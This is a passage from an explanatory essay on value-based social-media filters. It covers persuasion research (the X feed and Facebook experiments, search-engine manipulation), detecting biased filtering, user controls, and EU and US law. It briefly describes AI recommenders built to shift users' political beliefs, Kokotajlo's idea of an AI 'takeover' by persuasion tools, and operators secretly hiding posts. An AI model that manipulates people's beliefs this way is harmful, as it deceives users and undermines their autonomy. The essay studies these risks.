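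One reader suggested that truth might win in the end, as it arguably did after the early misuse of printing and radio, once more people had joined in. Kokotajlo replied that science, business and sports betting tend to reward people for being right, but religion and politics don't. This distinction is useful for judging filters, because Nora can check a claim about her mother's home by visiting it, but she can't check a claim about inspections across the state that way.

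Another reader argued that the problem isn't really about AI, because some values have always spread more easily than others. Kokotajlo agreed, but he thought that new tools could change which values spread, and could do so faster than people could adapt. The reader also pointed out that these changes may be irreversible, since people whose values have changed have no reason to want the old ones back.

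The comment most relevant to filters was that people who research a subject independently can be manipulated if a search engine selects their sources, and can still become more confident because the conclusion feels like their own. This can happen even if they reason well. Nora can discount a nursing-home company's claim that inspections are wasteful because she knows the company's interests. But if she comes to the same view after reading thirty posts by unconnected people, she has no reason to discount it unless she knows that somebody chose the posts.

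### Filters that people choose in order to believe more firmly

Kokotajlo also expected some people, perhaps many, to use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful believers in whatever they already believed. They wouldn't choose absurd beliefs, but everyone is wrong about something, and the tools would strengthen their mistaken beliefs along with the true ones. He called this an unusual kind of AI takeover, in which software strengthens a mistaken goal and people do all the planning and work.

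Value sliders would make this easy. A man who fears losing his faith could give tradition and rule conformity a weight of 1 and self-directed thoughts a weight of −1. A post by a friend who has begun to doubt would fall to the bottom of his feed, even if it made a better argument than any he had read on the subject.

It is hard to call this manipulation, because he knows what he is doing and is clear about how he wants to change. But he is consenting to hide posts he can't foresee, as Nora would be if she asked to hide stories about neglect. His choice is also less free if his church wrote the filter and expects its members to use it, or if his parents installed it when he was nine.

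Kokotajlo initially predicted that persuasion tools would leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader suggested that the number might stay the same while each ideology became "sticky", or harder to leave, which would still make compromise more difficult. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been wrong to emphasise the number. The reader's version fits filters more closely, because they are much better at keeping arguments away from believers than at reaching people outside the group.

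### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of this assumes that selecting what people see can change what they think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) provides some of the best evidence that it can. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the experiment, which 4,965 people completed.

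Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
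| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off changed the index by only 0.02, so leaving the algorithmic feed did not undo its influence. Neither switch affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

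Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing in a chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. Among people who had spent the summer with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than in the other group. If a manipulated filter worked similarly, users who deleted it could still be following the sources it had led them to.

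The largest change in the feed's make-up was in news organisations' share of posts, which fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing less news from the effect of seeing more posts by activists, so it is only indirect evidence about suppression.

The main finding also rests on only about 1,200 of the participants, those who started with the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting and were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who reject the default may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the experiment was too small to test this reliably.

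### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little

By contrast, three experiments during the 2020 American election greatly changed what people saw in their feeds without notably affecting their political attitudes, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Academics and Meta staff ran the experiments for three months on users who had consented.

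One experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP at George Washington University, reports that people with the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook.

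Another experiment comes closer to deliberate political suppression. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Facebook demote all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 participants, such sources supplied 36.2% of the content the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. On a typical day, the treated group saw 92 items from these sources and the control group saw 143.

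The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. This is strong evidence that being able to demote posts doesn't make it easy to change minds. It also weakens the worry that people who filter out opposing views will become more fixed in their own. If like-minded posts did much to harden beliefs, seeing a third fewer of them should have had some effect.

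Gauthier and colleagues think the Facebook and Instagram researchers may have found no effect because they switched the algorithm off for people who, by 2020, had used it for years and had already chosen whom to follow. This explanation fits the finding that switching the algorithm off on X had no detectable effect. It also fits earlier experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. In one from 2018, leaving Facebook did reduce political polarisation, perhaps because people lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's ranking.

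The same explanation works less well for the like-minded sources, because Facebook demoted the accounts people had chosen to follow. Nyhan and his co-authors suggest other reasons. News and explicitly political posts each made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook, people got information from many other places, and opinions are hard to change during a heated campaign. On X, by comparison, about half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected were political.

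Nyhan and his co-authors reduced exposure to like-minded sources because they thought increasing it would be harder to justify ethically. They warn that increasing exposure may not have the opposite effects of reducing it. The self-chosen filter that worries Kokotajlo increases exposure to like-minded sources.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. Neither project found an effect on affective polarisation. The effects on X were on opinions about current events, which are probably easier to change than party loyalty. The Facebook team could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the shift on X, although most of their estimates were much closer to zero. Their experiment also pushed liberals and conservatives in opposite directions, so it didn't test what would happen if an operator pushed everyone the same way.

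Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, which the paper on chronological feeds didn't report. So the control group in that experiment didn't have Facebook's usual feed, which makes the results weaker evidence about the ordinary algorithm.

### Biased search results

The idea that an operator could change votes by reordering information became widely known in 2015, when Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described the "search engine manipulation effect". *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, summarises their five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and says that biased results could shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. Experiments with lists of links are now mostly of historical interest because Google's results often begin with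 an AI-written answer, but people still cite the figures.

Epstein and Li's 2024 paper reports three experiments from 2016 in which people without strong opinions spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google whose results began with pages that favoured one side. The researchers asked for people's opinions before and after. They report the shifts as "manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side. These figures are easy to misread, so the last column below gives the same shifts as a share of everyone who saw biased results.

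| Topic | Chose the favoured side before | After | Manipulation power | Net shift among all who saw biased results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6% |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| Whether people are born gay | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5% |

A net shift of 10% to 15% is still large for 15 minutes of reading. But the researchers excluded anyone with a strong opinion, made the bias about as extreme as they could, and asked for opinions immediately afterwards, without checking later whether the new opinions lasted. Bonart and Schaer (2018), in *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results*, note that critics have said the effect sizes in the 2015 paper are exaggerated.

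Epstein and Li say that researchers have replicated the effect many times, in part or in full. Several of the studies they list come from Epstein's own group, but others don't, including one on how search results influence decisions about medical treatments. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a later test with a new measure of how one-sided a ranking is. American adults recorded their opinion on a question, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and then recorded their opinion again. The measure helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to an article. This suggests that ranking matters mainly because it affects what people read. If so, hiding an article would prevent any influence it might have had.

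Secrecy may matter less than critics of hidden influence assume. In the three experiments, between 29% and 50% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias. In a larger experiment from 2015, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted further, on average, than those who didn't. They may have read more closely. Still, the result counts against the argument that people would correct for a selection if they knew about it, and suggests a notice saying "this feed is filtered" might not protect them much.

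### Influence without evidence of intent

None of these experiments shows that a company set out to change anybody's politics. The tilt on X could result from an algorithm that favours posts with more engagement, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of a system built to hold attention. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. But they add that an algorithm's effects can depend on its owner's preferences.

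In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) studied intentional influence by rewarding recommenders directly for changing simulated users' political beliefs. One version was meant to polarise users and another to bring them together. Kasirzadeh and Evans, by contrast, rewarded their recommender only for clicks. Sparr says his thesis doesn't prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

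The lack of evidence of deliberate manipulation is only mildly reassuring, because a feed that an owner has biased on purpose could look the same as one biased by engagement ranking. To tell them apart, investigators would need evidence from outside the feed, such as internal messages, the filter's instructions or a record of who changed them.

### How long it would take to notice

Detecting even a simple bias takes a lot of data. Suppose 40 posts a week about the inspections would normally reach Nora, on average half in favour and half against, and the filter hides 4 of the 20 in favour. She then sees 16 in favour and 20 against, so the share in favour falls from 50% to about 44%.

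A single week like that would be unremarkable, because the news varies. Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of posts required is roughly:

posts needed = (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ gap)² = (1.4 × 18)² ≈ 635

The gap between the normal share and the filtered share is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. The 0.5 is the standard deviation for a single post when both sides are equally common, and the 2.8 comes from the two error rates. At 36 posts a week, Nora would need nearly 18 weeks, and the vote might be over by then.

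Even this is optimistic, because it assumes she sorts every post correctly and knows the true split is even. If she had to estimate the split from an unfiltered feed, she would need about 1,270 posts from each feed, which would take 35 weeks.

In 18 weeks, the filter would have hidden 72 posts. If Nora began undecided, assumed her feed was a fair sample and let each post change her odds by 1%, she would then be about 67% confident that the inspections were a bad idea. But this assumes that the effects add up and never fade. Participants in the Facebook experiment saw about 51 fewer like-minded items a day with no measurable change in their attitudes, so real readers probably change their views much less.

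People could detect the bias much faster by pooling the posts they see. A hundred users with the same bias in their feeds would see 3,600 posts a week, over five times as many as the test requires, and 18 users would see enough. They would need to see mostly different posts, since a hundred copies of the same 36 posts contain no more information than one copy.

Pooling works less well if the operator targets only some users. If the filter hid posts from just 10 of the 100, the combined share in favour would be 49.5%, and the test would need about 77,000 posts, or more than 19 weeks of everyone's data. Auditors could look for targeting by comparing groups, such as undecided and committed voters. But if they made 20 such comparisons at the 5% significance level, they would get one false alarm on average even if the filter targeted no one. Even with a clear result, they would know only that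 one side's posts were missing. To find out why, they would need the operator's records, and their access to those would depend on the law.

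## Whether user control and law can keep a filter loyal to its user

Many people on both sides would accept a value-based filter if its user could see what it does, change it, and stop using it. They would accept Nora's filter, for example, if she could find out that it hides stories about nursing homes, tell it to stop, and switch to something else if it didn't. The conditions address different failures, and a filter can meet one without meeting the others.

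### What a user can see

A readable profile would show Nora what the filter has concluded about her, but not what it has hidden as a result. In the scheme that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested, the profile is 19 numbers, which she could read and edit in a few minutes. But she couldn't tell from a weight of −0.5 on personal security that the filter had hidden the nursing-home stories, because that also depends on how the language model labelled each story. A profile in words, such as "avoids news about elderly care", would be clearer, but it might not match what the software does.

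A log of hidden posts, with a reason beside each, would show Nora the result. A filter with a threshold can keep one easily, but a filter that sorts posts leaves out so many that the log would soon be too long to read. A shorter log could list only the posts that the platform would have put in its first 20 and the filter didn't. It would have at most 20 entries, and those are the posts she loses by using the filter. A log would also put her privacy at risk, because a list of everything someone can't bear to read would be useful to a blackmailer or a hostile ex-husband.

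Knowing what a filter does may not be enough to protect people, since biased search results swayed even those who noticed the bias. This knowledge matters mostly because people need it to correct the filter or stop using it.

### Whether people change their settings

Trade reporters often say that hardly anyone uses these controls. Social Media Today, for example, wrote that people "generally don't bother", but gave no figures. The European Commission doesn't seem to have figures either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research that would cover how often people use the options for controlling their recommendations, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026).

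Before Gauthier and colleagues assigned anyone to a feed on X, 24% of their participants were already using the chronological one, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and switching feeds takes one tap, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would adjust a page of 19 sliders.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* argues that research has refuted the idea that users are apathetic. It cites one study in which people who typed requests in ordinary words felt more satisfied and in control than people who used menus or sliders, and another in which explanations and controls together increased users' trust. But both studies measured how people felt about a control that researchers gave them, not how many would have looked for it on their own.

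People may also give up on controls because they don't work. The same article describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" over 100 times and kept getting distressing medical posts. In a larger test of YouTube's controls in 2022, with more than 20,000 volunteers, Mozilla found that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%. If the buttons are this unreliable, low use doesn't show that people are happy with their feeds.

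So the reporters are probably right that most people leave their settings alone, but they haven't established it. Either way, a filter that stays loyal only when its user is diligent will fail a lot of people. An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute drew a similar conclusion. Its report, *Better Feeds* (2025), recommends giving users a choice of recommenders, but also calls for platforms to give minors a default feed that serves their long-term interests.

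### Safeguards that need less effort

Designers could build in protections that ask less of the user. Each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that expire | A choice outlasts the reasons for it | Repeated questions, which people learn to click away |
| Random samples of hidden posts | Mistakes that users never see and so can't report | Some unwelcome posts |
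| A limit on muting any one value | Users lose contact with values they might have come to hold | The filter overrides a choice the user made |
| Bridging posts, which people on opposing sides both tend to like | Users of different filters have too little in common | Users get posts they didn't ask for |
| Running the filter on the user's device | The operator exploits the profile | Smaller, less accurate models, and fewer records for auditors |

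Random samples work best alongside a log of hidden posts. Suppose Nora's filter has hidden 95 posts, and one of them names her mother's nursing home. If the filter shows her five of them at random, she has about a 5% chance of seeing that post, and she would have to look through about half of the hidden posts to have an even chance. With a log, she could search for the home's name, but she would have to think of doing so, whereas the filter would show her the sample automatically.

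A limit on muting has to apply to the feed itself, because limiting the weights users can set wouldn't be enough. Jeanne's original settings gave the Amazon vice-president's post a score of −9. If users couldn't set any weight below, say, −0.25, the score would rise to −2.25. But posts that express no values score 0, so she still wouldn't see it unless the feed ran short of those. If 27 of 270 posts express achievement, a random selection of 20 would include two of them on average, so the filter could instead guarantee her at least one.

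Even one limit on what users can mute may be too many. Someone who has left a strict religious community can have excellent reasons to mute tradition completely. If she can override the limit, it is only a default, but if she can't, the designer is deciding what she ought to face, which is what critics disliked about filters.

The evidence for bridging posts is modest, since promoting constructive posts had at most a small effect on polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

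Running the filter on Nora's phone keeps her profile away from the operator. If the filter learns only from her, it also has too little data to find that narrowing her interests improves its results. But whoever writes the software could still change its rules overnight with an update. The company would have no central records of what the filter hid, so auditors would have to rely on records donated by users.

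### Leaving a feed, and the Dutch case against Meta

European law already lets users of the largest platforms opt out of a personalised feed. According to the legal scholar Golunova's summary of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, platforms must explain how their recommenders work and make any option for changing them easy to reach (Article 27). Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling (Article 38). Profiling means analysing personal data automatically to predict things such as a person's interests.

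Facebook and Instagram offered a feed that didn't use profiling, but they switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. According to Fabbri, the court reasoned that moving around an app isn't a decision to undo an earlier choice, and that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months but introduced them in three, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

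The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days of noncompliance, so a company its size could afford to ignore the orders if it cared enough about the profiled feed. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million. The orders are preliminary and cover only Dutch users. Meta still disputes that it broke the DSA and has said it will argue the point in full proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri found that, as of July, the Commission had given platforms no official interpretation of their duties under Article 27(3), which covers users' choices.

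Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost useful functions. The appeal court didn't decide this issue because the group had not based a claim on it. A platform may therefore still be able to discourage people from choosing an unprofiled feed by removing functions from it.

The ruling is slightly at odds with settings that expire, since these also make people choose again. But Meta's apps changed the feed back without asking, whereas Nora could choose a period of three months herself, and the filter could ask her when it ended whether to continue.

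How far these articles cover a filter the user asked for depends on how the filter works. If a large platform infers Nora's values from her scrolling, it is profiling her, and Article 38 entitles her to an option without profiling, even if she once agreed to be profiled. If she sets the weights herself, the platform could argue that it isn't profiling her. It would still have to explain its main criteria under Article 27 and, on the Dutch court's reasoning, respect her choice between versions. A browser extension probably falls outside both articles, because it doesn't host other people's posts. Neither article requires a log of what the filter hid.

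Leaving a filter also may not undo all of its effects, because people may keep following the accounts a feed led them to, as seems to have happened on X. And if a filter has changed what someone wants, she may see no reason to leave.

### Middleware

The right to leave is more useful when users have good alternatives. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware, software from independent companies that would sit between a platform and its users. The platform would supply the posts, and each user would pick a provider to rank, label or hide them. Fukuyama has compared the big platforms' power over political debate to a loaded gun on a table, which is dangerous even if the people now in the room are decent. Middleware would divide that power among many companies without giving it to the government.

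Bluesky comes closest to this. Its users can choose among custom feeds and subscribe to independent moderation services, which label posts and accounts. For each kind of label, the user decides whether the app hides the post, shows a warning or does nothing. A service could in principle publish labels for all 19 Schwartz values. It would label each public post once for everybody, and the user's app could apply the weights, so the service would not need to know what anyone valued.

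The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who likes the idea, set out several practical problems with it in 2021, including privacy. To filter Nora's Facebook feed, a provider would have to read posts that her friends had shared only with their friends, without the consent of the people who posted them. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began with a quiz app that collected data about its users' friends. Middleware that handles only public posts avoids this problem, and a filter on the user's device reduces it.

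It is also unclear who would pay. Platforms could share their advertising revenue with providers, but then providers might earn more when people scroll for longer. Subscriptions avoid this, but only people who can afford them would get loyal filters. Keller also worried about the cost of moderation, since it requires understanding posts in every language and local context, and competing providers would repeat much of the same work. Language models have made this cheaper since she wrote, and providers could share labels.

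Some also fear that audiences will splinter further if everyone picks a provider who shares their outlook. Supporters can cite the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, but that experiment reduced people's exposure to such sources, and a filter run by a church or a party would increase it. Another reply is that most people would never switch, so the platform's default would remain a shared experience. This is probably true, but it also gives good reason to doubt that middleware would take much power away from platforms.

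### European rules against manipulation

User controls are little help against an operator who cheats. The owner of Nora's filter could hide posts that support the nursing-home inspections while her profile and settings looked as she had left them.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation of this kind since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, or techniques that work below a person's awareness. It applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban makes no exception for software the user asked for.

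The owner's scheme seems to fit the first part of this definition. It would be much harder to prove that a few dozen missing posts changed Nora's vote, or that a changed vote counts as significant harm. A filter that hid the stories only to spare her distress would probably be even further from breaking the ban.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add consumer-law rules. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms that it was still a proposal in early December. Article 10 would forbid businesses to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would apply to every business with an online interface, so it could cover the maker of a browser extension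 outside the DSA's scope, even if the user had chosen to install it. But a court would have to decide whether secretly leaving out posts counts as interface design.

The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). It might therefore apply to a free filter that used deceit to keep people scrolling. But a vote is not a transaction, so consumer law would be hard to use against an owner who only wanted to win the referendum.

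Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but decided against it partly because this might disrupt their business models. Yet among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects companies to make the choices so tedious that people blame the law, as with cookie banners.

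Social Democrats in the European Parliament want to go further and make non-personalised recommendations the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. That seems a reasonable starting point for value-based filters too. People who wanted a filter would only have to choose it once, and software would not infer anyone else's values.

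### American bills that would make platforms obey

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), written for American states, comes closest to turning user control into a legal duty. A platform would have to give users an easy way to say what they want it to recommend or block, and take "all reasonable steps" to comply. It couldn't make the service worse for people who did so, a point the Dutch courts left open. Its default feed would have to serve the long-term preferences users express in settings, ratings and surveys, not those the platform infers from clicks.

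The bill covers platforms that rank items using personal data, not counting settings the user selected. If Facebook offered value sliders, it would have to obey them because it also uses other personal data. An independent filter that used only sliders would be exempt from the whole bill, including the duty to obey them. The exemption makes sense for an honest operator, since a filter with fixed weights has little opportunity to learn how to change its user, but it also covers a dishonest operator whose filter quietly departs from the sliders.

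The bill would produce some of the evidence that researchers lack. Platforms would have to leave the recommender unchanged for a group of users for at least 12 months, publish results for that group and for everyone else, and pay for an independent audit. But the results would measure how well the feed served users' expressed preferences, so a filter that had made people easier to please could still score well. Giving both groups the same values questionnaire at the start and the end would help detect this.

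Minnesota has tried this approach twice. According to the Minnesota House Research Department's *H.F. 4400*, a bill there would have required platforms' algorithms to respect what users said they wanted to see. The Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act (2024), which took effect in July 2025, has a milder section. Its 2025 text, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, requires platforms to explain how they assess users' expressed preferences and how much weight they give them, but doesn't require them to follow those preferences. The Act's *Definitions* also exclude time spent, comments and reshares from "expressed preferences". These exclusions are cautious, perhaps too cautious for reshares, since the posts that people reposted on X matched their values better than the posts they liked.

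In March 2026, Minnesota senators introduced *SF 4380*, which follows the model bill closely. By 11 April, the Legislature had recorded no further Senate action on it except adding a co-author. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* says that legislators have also introduced the full model in Illinois and parts of it in Alabama. The damages are much larger than the Dutch penalty. At $5,000 per user per violation, one breach affecting 100,000 people could cost a platform $500 million.

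### Whether curation counts as free speech

Platforms would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. When Minnesota considered a bill on algorithms and engagement limits in 2024, the trade association CCIA (2024) objected that the bill interfered with platforms' editorial discretion.

This objection has strong precedents. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. It held that a newspaper's choice of material, "whether fair or unfair", is an exercise of editorial judgment. In *Hurley* (1995), it gave parade organisers similar protection.

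Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, argues that courts should protect an AI editor less than a human one. Free-speech law exists partly to protect people's autonomy and self-government, and Peters thinks that software that manipulates what people want undermines both. Peters also argues that a company gives up control over the decisions it delegates to AI, so it has a weaker claim that they are its own expression. This second argument is less convincing, because companies still choose what the software optimises and, as Peters describes, add their own rules.

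In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority said that platforms engage in protected expression when they put together a feed according to their own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave online. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law on personalised feeds for minors, partly because it thought that whether such a feed is expressive depends on how the platform's algorithm works.

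An operator therefore has a strong claim to protection when its filter applies the operator's own idea of good content. But if the user chose the weights, it is harder for the operator to argue that a duty to follow them interferes with its own speech. This makes the model bill's rule on obeying users easier to defend. A law that required bridging posts, or limited how far users could mute a value, would be much harder to defend, because the state would be forcing feeds to include material that neither the operator nor the user had chosen, much as Florida did with newspapers.

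The same precedents might protect the owner who hides posts about the inspections, since a newspaper can slant its coverage. But newspapers don't usually claim that their readers' values decide what gets printed. If the owner told Nora that her values decided what the filter hid, a state attorney general could sue for deception under ordinary consumer law. The court would only need to decide whether the filter did what its owner had said it would, not whether her feed was fair.
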